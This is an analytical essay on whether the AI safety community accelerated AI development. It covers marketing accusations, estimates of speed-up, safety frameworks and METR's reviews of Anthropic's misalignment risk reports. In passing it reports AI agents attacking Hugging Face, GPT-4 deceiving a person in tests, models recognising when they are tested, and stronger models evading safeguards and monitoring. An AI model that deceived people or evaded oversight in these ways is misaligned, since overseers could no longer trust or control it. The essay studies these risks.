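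Other critics say that talk of extinction distracts from harm that is already happening. The linguist Emily Bender described the companies' warnings as "unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), and said they drew attention away from environmental damage and exploited workers. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, add that distant risks don't threaten today's profits, because either people keep control of AI and business continues, or they lose control and profits no longer matter. This is true of extinction itself, but measures to prevent it can threaten today's profits. The pause that signatories of the 2023 letter wanted would have stopped the companies from training their next models.

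Torres thinks some of the accused want power as well as money, because they present themselves as the people governments should consult. In Salon, Torres compares this to drilling a hole in a boat and then announcing, "The only way to avoid drowning is to make me captain."

The accusation became more specific in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos. The company considered the model too good at finding security weaknesses to release widely, so it gave access only to selected organisations. Altman told the podcaster Ashlee Vance that this was "clearly incredible marketing", according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). He compared it to threatening to drop a bomb on people and then selling them a shelter for $100 million. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, quoted in *Anthropic's Mythos and the PR battle over AI risk*,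 complained of "purposely vague language" and asked whether the company wanted more investment without scrutiny.

In June Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, just over a week after confidentially filing to sell shares, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026). Critics can see this as a publicity campaign followed by a sale, but a company that wanted time to reduce the danger would also have restricted access before a wider release. The restrictions kept most customers from paying for Mythos in the meantime, although scarcity can make a product more desirable.

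Altman had a commercial interest in criticising a competitor, and his own company was soon open to the same charge. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that, within a single fortnight that June, both companies published papers calling for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed to sell shares. Richard Seymour argued in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that when insiders warn of extinction, they mean that their work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment.

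According to the BBC's *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them*, the companies' leaders reply that they are warning the public about a future that is coming anyway, and that safety is a priority. Coxon wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) partly defends the companies on the grounds that they work with new models weeks before the public sees them and have early training results months ahead, so their warnings may refer to progress that isn't public yet. This early access makes the warnings more believable, but also harder for outsiders to check.

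Recent accidents are hard to explain as publicity. Editors at the news site TechCrunch discussed an internal OpenAI model's attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026). One editor, Kirsten Korosec, thought such stories could raise a company's value by making its technology look advanced, whether or not anyone intended this. Her colleague Sean O'Kane thought the companies simply seemed to lack full control of their models.

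### Who warns and who stays cheerful

Most leaders of the companies with the most AI to sell have played down fears about it, though they would have reason to spread those fears if fear sold AI. Microsoft's Satya Nadella said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of a murderous AI overlord overhyped. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who has probably gained more from the boom than anyone, compared AI to a microwave oven. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly asked Musk in 2014 to tone down his warnings because he feared they would give lawmakers the wrong impression of companies like Facebook.

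This is good evidence against an industry-wide plan, but weaker evidence about start-ups, which have no established business to protect and need to make investors believe in something new. Altman spoke less about extinction as OpenAI grew. In November 2023 he said he didn't think humanity would go extinct, and he didn't mention extinction in an essay about AI's future that he published in September 2024. He may have changed his mind, or he may have found that fear now hurt him with regulators more than it helped him raise money.

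The evidence from advertisements is similar. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found that they promoted efficiency and enterprise, showing AI organising book clubs and helping with eulogies. He still thinks warnings are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not", because they suggest that a technology able to end civilisation can also handle your email. But in their paid advertising, companies evidently expect reassurance to work better on consumers than fear. Warnings could still impress investors, who look for different things.

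Many people who warn about AI have little to gain from doing so. Coxon gave up his job. More than 100 professors signed the May 2023 statement, including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die", according to DT Next's *DoomsdAI*. Such a book can bring its authors sales and fame, but it is a strange way to promote AI companies. Warnings also create public opposition and have led to laws that restrict the companies.

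Some critics think the companies' behaviour proves they are insincere. *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, an opinion piece, argues that if companies believed their own warnings, they would be morally obliged to change course and push others to do the same. If they don't, it suggests, they may be trying to raise their share price or attract engineers who share such fears. It also mentions a charge by the investor and White House adviser David Sacks that Anthropic uses fear to win regulations that hold back smaller competitors. But people who sincerely fear a technology may keep building it because they expect less careful rivals to build it anyway. Their reasoning may be wrong or self-serving even if their fear is real.

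### True warnings can attract money too

Serazio and the *Toxoplasma* essay both acknowledge that whether a warning is true is a separate question from whether it attracts investment. The more accurate a warning is about what AI can do, the less difference it probably makes to investment in the long run. If a model can find security holes that experts have missed, customers will discover this when they use it, and investors will notice the revenue. Investors may learn this a few weeks or months sooner from the warning. An exaggerated warning could attract money that the product never would have, but only until customers were disappointed.

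Staying silent would also have had drawbacks. One reader of the *Toxoplasma* essay asked what worried people were supposed to do if warning that AI could kill everyone only made others want to build it. The only alternative the reader offered was to dismiss AI as empty hype so that investors would lose interest, but that lie would have been too obvious to fool anyone for long.

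## By how many months or years did the safety community advance AI as a whole?

Habryka and Pace thought the safety community had probably made AI arrive considerably sooner, but they gave no figure. Readers of *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* who tried to estimate one in 2023 mentioned numbers from under four years to 40 years. Cottier's estimate of six months for GPT-3 and the estimate of one to 16 weeks for ChatGPT each cover a single product, so they leave out most of the effect that founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic may have had.

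### The published totals

A reader started the discussion after overhearing part of a conversation and getting the impression that one of the office's organisers suspected the community had sped up AI by more than a decade. The reader could see how the community might have had a large effect. It helped companies like DeepMind start early, and these companies wanted AGI, not just small commercial gains. Their ambition made it respectable to spend millions of dollars training general models, which brought forward the demand for better chips and methods. But the reader thought this had moved the start of the work much more than the end. Even if the community had given AI a ten-year head start, the reader expected a world without the community to reach AGI less than four years after ours.

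Another reader was "very angry about what happened" and put the expected speed-up at about five years. A third respondent gave a 3% chance that people close to the rationalists had sped up AI by more than a decade. The argument for a limit of about ten years was that, unless chips stopped improving, they would become cheap enough within a decade for someone to try what the companies were doing in 2023. A member of the team that revived LessWrong in 2017 had assumed that people were thinking of 10 to 40 years, and was surprised to hear figures as low as five.

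| Who and when | Question answered | Figure | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader, 2023 | How much later would AGI arrive without a ten-year head start? | Under 48 months | Argument about chips and investors, no calculation |
| Second reader, 2023 | How large was the speed-up? | About five years in expectation | Judgement, no reasons given |
| Third answer, 2023 | Did people close to the rationalists speed up AI by more than a decade? | 3% chance | Judgement |
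| LessWrong team member, 2023 | How large did other people think the speed-up was? | 10–40 years | Impression of other people's views |
| Christiano, 2022–23 | How much faster is progress if a tenth of researchers do safety work and ignore side effects? | Under 1% | Rule of thumb about research |

None of these figures comes from a model or a data set. The first reader at least gave reasons that other people can check. The 10–40 year figure should carry almost no weight, because the person who mentioned it was describing what others seemed to believe.

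The five-year and 3% figures are compatible. An expected value is an average weighted by probability, so someone who thinks speed-ups of one year and nine years are equally likely has an expected value of five years. The second reader gave no range, so they may have thought there was a good chance the effect was small.

A speed-up of 40 years is very hard to believe. DeepMind opened in 2010, so it would mean that without the safety community, other companies following the same path at the same speed would not have begun until 2050. One reader listed researchers who would have worked on AI even without LessWrong, including Hinton, Bengio, LeCun, Sutskever and Hassabis. The list makes a delay of several decades implausible, but it doesn't rule out one of several years, since Hassabis might have spent those years looking for a backer.

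### Why Christiano's figure is so much smaller

A speed-up of less than 1% lasting ten years would bring AGI forward by about five weeks at most. This is far less than five years, but Christiano was counting only the side effects of safety research, not the founding of companies or the deliberate scaling that he thought mattered far more. If he and the second reader are both right, nearly all of the five years came from founding companies and scaling up models.

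Some people thought the limit was too low even for research. One of them told Christiano that safety researchers had some of the most valuable ideas in the field because they were unusually good at picturing AGI. This critic cited RLHF as an example and expected interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, to inspire better designs. Christiano replied that safety researchers had interesting ideas, but so did everyone else, and most of the ideas had little effect on progress. Another participant could not name a leading model that had become more accurate because of interpretability research.

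When Christiano answered questions online in 2021, he said that people often overestimated how much they could change the world by accident, and that the calculations usually didn't support such worries. A reader raised a broader objection, arguing that if safety researchers were broadly correct about AI, they were probably right about important things that the rest of the field was getting wrong. They might therefore contribute "as much as a much larger fraction of the field". The reader also thought Christiano sometimes overestimated how obvious his ideas were to other researchers.

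Christiano's rule of thumb is that 10% more capabilities researchers would speed up progress by about 3%. If those extra researchers understood where AI is heading so well that each was worth five ordinary ones, they would count as 50% more researchers. Progress would then be 13–15% faster, assuming the rule can be stretched that far. Over ten years, that would save more than a year instead of a few weeks.

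GPT-3 supports the reader's objection, because a small group was right about scale while richer companies hesitated. But being right about the dangers of AGI doesn't mean knowing how to build it, and the transformer came from outside the safety community. The objection applies to the few people who acted on an unusual and correct belief about how to make AI more powerful, so it doesn't justify multiplying the estimated influence of everyone who worried about catastrophe.

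### How a head start shrinks

The first reader's distinction between the start and the end can be written as a formula. Suppose AGI takes D years from the start of serious work in our world. In another world the work starts H years later but moves r times as fast, so it takes D/r years and ends in year H + D/r. Subtracting D gives the delay:

delay = H + D/r − D = H − D(1 − 1/r)

Suppose our world has a five-year head start and takes 15 years to reach AGI. If the late world moves 1.25 times as fast, it takes 12 years and finishes in year 17, two years after ours. If it moves 1.5 times as fast, it takes ten years and finishes in year 15, which erases the whole head start.

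| Head start | Same speed | 1.1 times as fast | 1.25 times as fast | 1.5 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 years | 0.6 years | None | None |
| 5 years | 5 years | 3.6 years | 2 years | None |
| 10 years | 10 years | 8.6 years | 7 years | 5 years |

The figures are for D = 15. For a two-year head start, the formula gives a negative delay in the last two columns, which would mean the late world overtakes ours. That is unlikely, because the late world would have similar chips and less experience. It could happen if the early start had also slowed AI later, for example by frightening governments into strict regulation.

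Small changes in r make a large difference, and nobody knows what r would have been. The first reader's estimate implies a fairly high r. If AGI takes 20 years in our world, a world that starts ten years late must do the same work in under 14 years to finish less than four years behind. That requires progress more than 1.43 times as fast as ours.

The reader thought this was realistic because video games and other industries would have kept improving chips. A gaming card like Nvidia's 4090 would still have existed by 2023, though probably with less of the circuitry that speeds up neural networks. As computing became cheaper, more people could have afforded to try large models, until one of them convinced investors. The reader had once tinkered with fringe AI projects and thought they would have been among those who noticed. Researchers in this delayed world would then have made the early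 discoveries quickly, because they already had the chips for much larger models.

How quickly the late world catches up depends on whether each advance needs an idea that builds on the one before, which would force it through the same slow sequence, or whether most ideas just make the available computing more useful, which would let it catch up quickly. In 2021 Christiano gave better than even odds to the second view. He thought ideas such as attention, the transformer's central mechanism, were probably best seen as multiplying hardware progress. The first reader also thought several other designs could have matched the transformer. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the older LSTM design fell further behind the transformer as training compute grew, so at least one obvious alternative would have been a poor substitute.

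At the growth rates Epoch AI measured, cheaper chips alone would make up for only about a fifth of a delay. They would shorten a ten-year delay to about eight years, which is twice the first reader's limit. The rest of the catching up would have to come from faster growth in spending or from methods that researchers had developed for other purposes in the meantime.

If progress depends on the logarithm of training compute, moving 1.25 times as fast requires compute to grow about sixfold a year instead of 4.2-fold, and moving 1.5 times as fast requires almost ninefold growth. A company as rich as Google could probably have managed that while its models were small, since early training runs used a tiny part of its budget. It would have been much harder once a single run cost hundreds of millions of dollars and chip factories were struggling to meet demand. The late world would therefore probably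 have caught up quickly at first and more slowly later. The formula doesn't capture this because it uses one value of r throughout.

### How long would the next company have waited?

The most important unknown is the length of the head start. Cottier's estimate of six months doesn't measure this, because he asked what would have happened without GPT-3 and assumed DeepMind still existed. Estimating the effect of the whole community, defined most widely, means imagining AI without DeepMind as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's other researchers would then be the most obvious group to have built the first comparable model.

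A rough estimate can start from Cottier's dates. His central estimate is that, without GPT-3, Google would have finished PaLM around May 2022, about 31 months after OpenAI finished training GPT-3. His 90% interval implies a head start of 26 to 43 months.

Cheaper chips would reduce the 31 months to about 25. If AGI arrives ten years after GPT-3 in our world, and the world where GPT-3 came late moves 1.25 times as fast after its own GPT-3, the 31-month delay shrinks to about seven months. At 1.35 times as fast, the delay disappears.

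These figures could be too low, because Google might have waited longer without DeepMind and OpenAI to compete with. It would also have lacked their research, including the scaling laws and RLHF. The figures could be too high, because another company might have built a comparable model before Google did. AI21 Labs finished its large model five months before PaLM, although it had GPT-3 as an example. A delay of several months to about two years is easier to defend than one of five years. A five-year delay would require that Google and every other rich company ignored large language models until the middle of the decade, or that AI progressed more slowly even after they started.

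The estimate also attributes everything DeepMind and OpenAI did to the safety community. People who don't count Musk, Altman and Hassabis as part of that community would have to ask whether each company would have existed anyway, and their total would be smaller.

### A later, faster and less careful path

David Manheim wrote his essay about a world without Yudkowsky's influence to challenge the assumption that people there would have had more time to make AI safe. He thinks someone would eventually have noticed that larger models worked better, and that "later discovery means progress accelerates faster, with far less attention paid to safety".

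In his story, AlexNet still appears, but companies start buying large numbers of chips for AI years later than they really did. Google researchers still develop the transformer to improve translation. With no OpenAI to promote them, the first large language models are a minor product that cloud companies rent to businesses. Few people train models on human preferences, because it is expensive and customers can block bad words themselves. Hobbyists are the first to train much larger models, on stolen data, and the big companies quietly copy the idea.

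By then, chips are so much better that a model the size of GPT-4 costs millions of dollars to train instead of $100 million or more. At the beginning of 2027, companies are spending billions on models far beyond GPT-4. They fund the work themselves and mostly use the best models internally, so outsiders think progress has stalled. There are accidents. In one, a hospital program writes discharge plans in jargon, and nurses copy them without fully understanding them. Companies respond by adding dashboards. By the time anyone takes the larger danger seriously, AI is running much of the economy and it is probably too late.

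In terms of the formula, Manheim imagines a large head start and a very high r, so AGI is hardly delayed. But his story also includes a lucky event that has little to do with Yudkowsky. During the pandemic, ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, licenses its technology to several other firms. This lets chip production grow much faster than it has in reality, and without it the companies would find it harder to catch up.

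The secrecy is also convenient for the story because it would tend to slow the late world down. ChatGPT and GPT-3 attracted money partly because outsiders could see what they did. A company that hides its best models has to pay for them itself, and its rivals don't learn what is possible. The story also removes more than the safety community. Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell never worry about AI in it either, so it can't show what would have happened if established researchers had raised the alarm without LessWrong or effective altruism.

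Manheim's argument about the pace is stronger. If companies need ten years to get from something like GPT-3 to AGI in our world, they would need under seven in a world where progress is 1.5 times as fast. Researchers and governments would then have about three years less to study capable models before AGI arrived, even if it arrived on the same date. An estimate of acceleration in months doesn't capture this difference. But the size of the difference depends on the same unknown r as the delay does, so it is no better established.

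### Faster progress at Anthropic

In late 2026 two groups produced numerical estimates of the influence of Anthropic, the company with the clearest ties to the safety community. Both groups used much more careful methods than the 2023 thread did.

The first comes from METR, the testing organisation Barnes founded. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

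The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of general capability. Scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI helping with research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration.

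Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers.

A company that improves its models at twice its old rate for a year ends up a year ahead of its own earlier trend. That doesn't mean Anthropic has brought AGI forward by a year, because its rivals may be speeding up too and would keep making progress without it. METR's comparison also begins three years after Anthropic was founded, so it provides no evidence about whether founding Anthropic, or DeepMind in 2010, sped up AI.

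The assessment shows that a company can move well above its previous pace for a year, but this gives little support to a high value of r, because most of the extra speed came from AI tools. A world that started late would get equally good tools only when it reached the same stage, and it would then speed up just as ours has, so the gap between the two worlds would stay the same. To catch up, the late world would need an advantage that ours didn't have at the same stage, such as cheaper chips or richer investors.

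### A six-week delay worth two or three days

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks. He said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and its security against theft (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

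The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), who reported the estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thought the group's model slightly underestimated the effect. Anthropic's researchers can keep developing better methods during the delay and use them when pretraining begins.

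Lifland expected more from a rule that Anthropic is trying out, under which it waits 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve AI. He also estimated the effect of a longer version that Amodei recommended for the law:

| Change | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
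| 60–90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. Each delay is more than twice as long as the wait because the wait applies to one model after another and its effects build up. Both delays are still much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped to gain by slowing AI down, because researchers can carry on with the previous model during the wait.

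These results support the first reader's view that the start of a piece of work can move much further than its end. No fixed rate converts one shift into the other, since the six-week delay shrinks by about 95% by the time dangerous capabilities arrive, while the 14-day wait more than doubles. It would be a mistake to apply the first ratio to a five-year head start and conclude that the safety community brought AGI forward by only three or four months. Anthropic postponed one training run and kept its researchers at work, whereas a world without OpenAI or DeepMind would also have lost those companies' research.

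The forecasts cover a period in which AI does a growing share of the research and several companies are at a similar level of progress. In 2015, people did nearly all the research, and few companies were trying to build AGI. A small group could have delayed AI much more by leaving the field then than Anthropic can by postponing a training run now.

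## Who deserves credit for safer models and company safeguards?

Estimates of acceleration can start from a date. For example, GPT-3 came out in May 2020, and people can argue about when a rival would have built something similar. A catastrophe that never happened has no date, and it is hard to tell whether a safeguard prevented it. People therefore usually credit activities they expect to reduce risk, such as research, testing and company rules, although nobody has observed the reduction.

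Waiting longer provides little evidence about whether a safeguard works. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe each year without the safeguard and a 5% chance with it. A year without a catastrophe is then 95% likely with the safeguard and 90% likely without it, a ratio of only 1.06 to 1. It would take about 43 such years in a row to favour the view that the safeguard works by 10 to 1, even though it halves the risk. If the catastrophe is human extinction, anyone alive to check the record would find no catastrophe in it, whether or not the safeguard worked.

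Researchers look at smaller failures and test results instead, but these are also hard to interpret. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026, thinks it is partly luck that Anthropic has had no incident as severe as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face (*Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton, 2026). Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but training may just have taught the models to do well on those tests. METR (2026) warned in a March review that models' awareness of being tested could also weaken such assessments.

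### Did academics do more than the safety community?

Most academic AI researchers don't belong to the safety community, but there are so many of them that even their incidental contributions could add up. In 2020 an effective altruist tried to estimate how much. The argument was that some work makes AI both more useful and safer. For example, a system that breaks down when its input is noisy is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. Some of this work might also help to control AGI, if AGI turns out to resemble current systems. The estimate used this formula:

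SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

SR is the share of academic AI work relevant to controlling AGI. C is the share that makes AI more capable, and CS is the part of C that also helps with short-term safety. S is the share directly about short-term safety, and SL is the part of S that also helps in the long term.

The author estimated that the field has 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists, but had to guess the shares and warned readers not to trust the resulting averages. As an invented example, if C is 90%, CS is 5%, S is 5% and SL is 10%, then SR is 0.95%, equivalent to 855 researchers in a field of 90,000. The author assumed that work aimed at something else was 80% less effective than work aimed at AGI, which reduces the 855 to 171. By comparison, a review of the safety research published in 2019 covered about 110 researchers, most of them in or close to the effective altruist movement.

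The result depends mainly on the 80% discount. One commenter said that not having AGI in mind might make research only 10% less useful, but wouldn't have been surprised if it made it 98% less useful. A 98% discount would reduce the 171 researchers to 17. Another commenter thought the community did about 70% of the work when weighted by its value. With the invented shares above, that implies a discount of about 95%.

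Critics wanted a larger discount because they thought alignment needed focused attention, and that people working on other problems would rarely solve its hardest parts by accident. One gave the example of formal methods, which prove that a program meets a precise specification. Many academics work on these methods, but nobody knows how to write a specification for "doesn't manipulate us", so the proofs can't yet help with that problem.

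The author also left out some of academia's advantages, such as experienced supervisors, students and government funding. As a check, the author listed nine useful academic contributions from about two decades, but judged two of the community's contributions from 2019 more significant than any of them. A critic said this didn't fit the claim that the two groups were about equally productive. The author replied that the nine were just examples that came to mind.

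The argument makes it hard to believe that academics contributed almost nothing. It can't show which group contributed more, because the academic total can change tenfold depending on one guess. Adding up researchers also assumes that one kind of safety work can replace another. If a safe AGI needs both robustness and good goals, a thousand people working on robustness can't make up for nobody working on goals.

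### What would companies have built anyway?

The researcher Ben Garfinkel gives the example of a house-cleaning robot. If its developers tell it only to minimise dust, it may throw away dusty valuables or rip open a cushion to reach the dust inside. Nobody would buy such a robot, so its developers have to give it better goals before they can sell it. Garfinkel sees this as a large economic incentive to solve part of the alignment problem.

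Companies face similar pressure with language models. A chatbot that insults customers is hard to sell, and so is an agent that deletes their files or gives their passwords to strangers. One person who installed AI systems in hospital radiology clinics had to develop extra models to check that each image showed the right part of the body. Companies would have built safeguards like these even if nobody had feared extinction. They would also have developed RLHF or some substitute for it, whatever its effect on the speed of AI.

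The incentive is weaker when most of the harm would fall on other people. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is at most $100 million. They would therefore lose money by paying for a $1 billion safeguard that removes the danger, even though it would be well worth the price to society.

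Filters that stop a model from helping to make biological weapons are a likely example. They cost money and may block legitimate scientists, while the people they protect mostly aren't customers. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) reproduces a reply to the AI safety campaigner Nathan Calvin in which Amodei listed them among safety measures that had been commercially costly for Anthropic. Mowshowitz agreed that the measures were costly, but thought that other considerations had forced Anthropic to take several of them.

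Companies will also devote a lot of resources to safety once a danger is obvious. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new system for monitoring its agents has a compute overhead of about 20%. Any company whose agents had attacked another company would have had good reason to watch them more closely, and OpenAI might have done so without pressure from people worried about extinction. Benton argues that competition makes every leading company invest too little in safety. If he is right, the community can most plausibly claim credit for safeguards that companies adopted before an accident forced them to.

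Good behaviour in today's products may not carry over to stronger systems. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher evhub (2025) called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. If commercial pressure produced most of the current good behaviour, it might do much less to make a model behave well when that model can deceive the people checking it.

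### What did the safety community add?

Three of the community's best-known contributions are dangerous-capability evaluations, safety frameworks and interpretability. Evaluations test whether a model could, for example, escape its developers' control or help someone make a weapon. A safety framework is a company's published set of rules for what it will do if a model becomes dangerous.

| Contribution | Who developed it | Who paid at first | Was anyone else close? |
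|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Barnes's team, and safety staff at AI companies | Donors and AI companies | Yes for hacking and weapons, less so for loss of control |
| Safety frameworks | Barnes's team and Anthropic | Donors and Anthropic | Governments had begun to ask for similar policies |
| Interpretability | Academics and company researchers | Universities and AI companies | Yes, though most academics had different aims |

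**Evaluations.** METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, a charity that Christiano founded. Barnes's team there tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and the often repeated story of the model deceiving a person came from those tests. By early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were taking part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside their own companies, as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes.

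Some of this testing would have happened anyway. Companies already paid security experts to attack their systems, and they needed to know what their models could do in order to sell them. In *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), Microsoft called for mandatory government tests of the most advanced models before release, citing loss-of-control incidents from the previous six months. Such incidents would probably have persuaded companies to test for loss of control by 2026 even without METR. But Barnes's team had started about three years earlier, when few people outside the community were interested.

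**Interpretability.** Academics had long tried to explain what neural networks do. In 2017, David Bau and colleagues at MIT published a method for labelling what individual units in an image network respond to. Chris Olah worked on similar questions at Google and OpenAI, and then at Anthropic, which he co-founded. The person who worked with radiology clinics estimated that more than 90% of academic research on explaining AI did very little to show how models work, because it aimed mainly to increase people's trust in them. On that view, the community contributed by keeping a small and laborious line of research going, and AI companies paid for much of it. It is less clear how much safer this research has made any model.

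### How safety frameworks developed

Barnes's team developed the idea of a "responsible scaling policy" in 2023. A company that adopts one names the abilities that would make a model dangerous and tests for them. It also promises to stop training or releasing stronger models until it has safeguards to match. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023 and, in the announcement, credited Barnes's team with originating the approach. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework later that year and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024, according to The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026). State laws now build on practices the companies designed themselves, as Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*.

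The community therefore has a good claim to have proposed the frameworks, which the three companies adopted within about a year of each other. If nobody in the community had thought of them, governments might have asked companies for something similar a little later, or the incidents of 2026 might have led companies to write such rules. In the second case, the community would have brought the rules forward by about three years. But if the community had never existed, the companies that needed the rules would have been different or would not have existed either, since its members helped start all three.

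A framework reduces risk only if it leads a company to do something it wouldn't otherwise have done. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that Anthropic's policy had so far applied mainly to dangerous misuse by people. The filters against biological weapons are therefore the best evidence that the policy changed what Anthropic did, though Anthropic might have built weaker filters even without the policy. Karnofsky, who had arranged Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, co-wrote the sabotage report.

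The companies have since loosened some of their promises. Each company writes its own thresholds, judges whether it has kept to them and can rewrite them whenever it likes. The AI Downside reports that OpenAI added a clause letting it lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model first. Calvin complained that the third version of Anthropic's policy dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally when it couldn't show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. By then, Anthropic had revised the policy further, with new versions taking effect on 29 April, 26 May and 8 July 2026.

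Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top", in which the company raises the standard for everyone by showing that AI can be built responsibly. The spread of frameworks in 2023 and 2024 supports him. But rivals that copy each other's promises may also copy the exceptions, and OpenAI's clause explicitly ties its standard to what its competitors do.

Anthropic now publishes long reports on the risks from its models, and METR reviews parts of them. The reports give outsiders claims to check, and the checks haven't always supported those claims. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from models automating research was very low. In August Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that a gap in its filters against chemical and biological weapons had gone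 unnoticed for eleven months, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

No known catastrophe resulted from the gap. If Anthropic had never found it, people might have counted those eleven months as evidence that the filters worked.

By late 2026 companies were still changing their frameworks, and they were also doing some of the work they had promised. OpenAI had begun to rewrite its framework after its model Astra came close to a critical threshold for hacking. Anthropic had aimed to build an internal system that could find ways around its weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined, and it reported in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it had met this goal in October, almost three months early.

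### METR's review of October 2026

The most direct outside judgement of what the safeguards achieved is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October 2026. The three METR researchers examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

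They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also began its own case with the models' limits, claiming that they were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful things without being noticed. It was less sure of its safeguards, which it rated only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model turned out to be misaligned everywhere and Anthropic didn't know.

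A simple formula shows what this does to claims of credit:

risk = chance that the model is able to cause a catastrophe × chance that it tries, if able × chance that the safeguards fail, if it tries

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the three chances are 1%, 20% and 50%. The risk is then 0.1%. Without safeguards it would be 0.2%, so the safeguards halve the risk but remove only 0.1 percentage points. If a later model has a 50% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe and nothing else changes, the risk is 5% with the safeguards and 10% without them. The same safeguards now remove 5 percentage points, 50 times as much.

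The people who built the safeguards therefore deserve little credit for the absence of a catastrophe up to July 2026, at least from misaligned models. Their work may still prove very valuable, because safeguards that companies develop on weak models could protect people from strong ones, if the safeguards still work on them. But if the risk without safeguards is 10% and a stronger model can evade them 90% of the time, they reduce the risk only to 9%.

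Nobody deserves much credit for the models' limits either, except people who slowed AI down. Whoever sped AI up helped to reduce those limits, which were the protection METR relied on most. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR had also agreed that the risk was low partly because the models' capabilities were limited, and models had improved a great deal by the following October. On 5 November 2026, METR judged in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from automated research had still been low in July, but it thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

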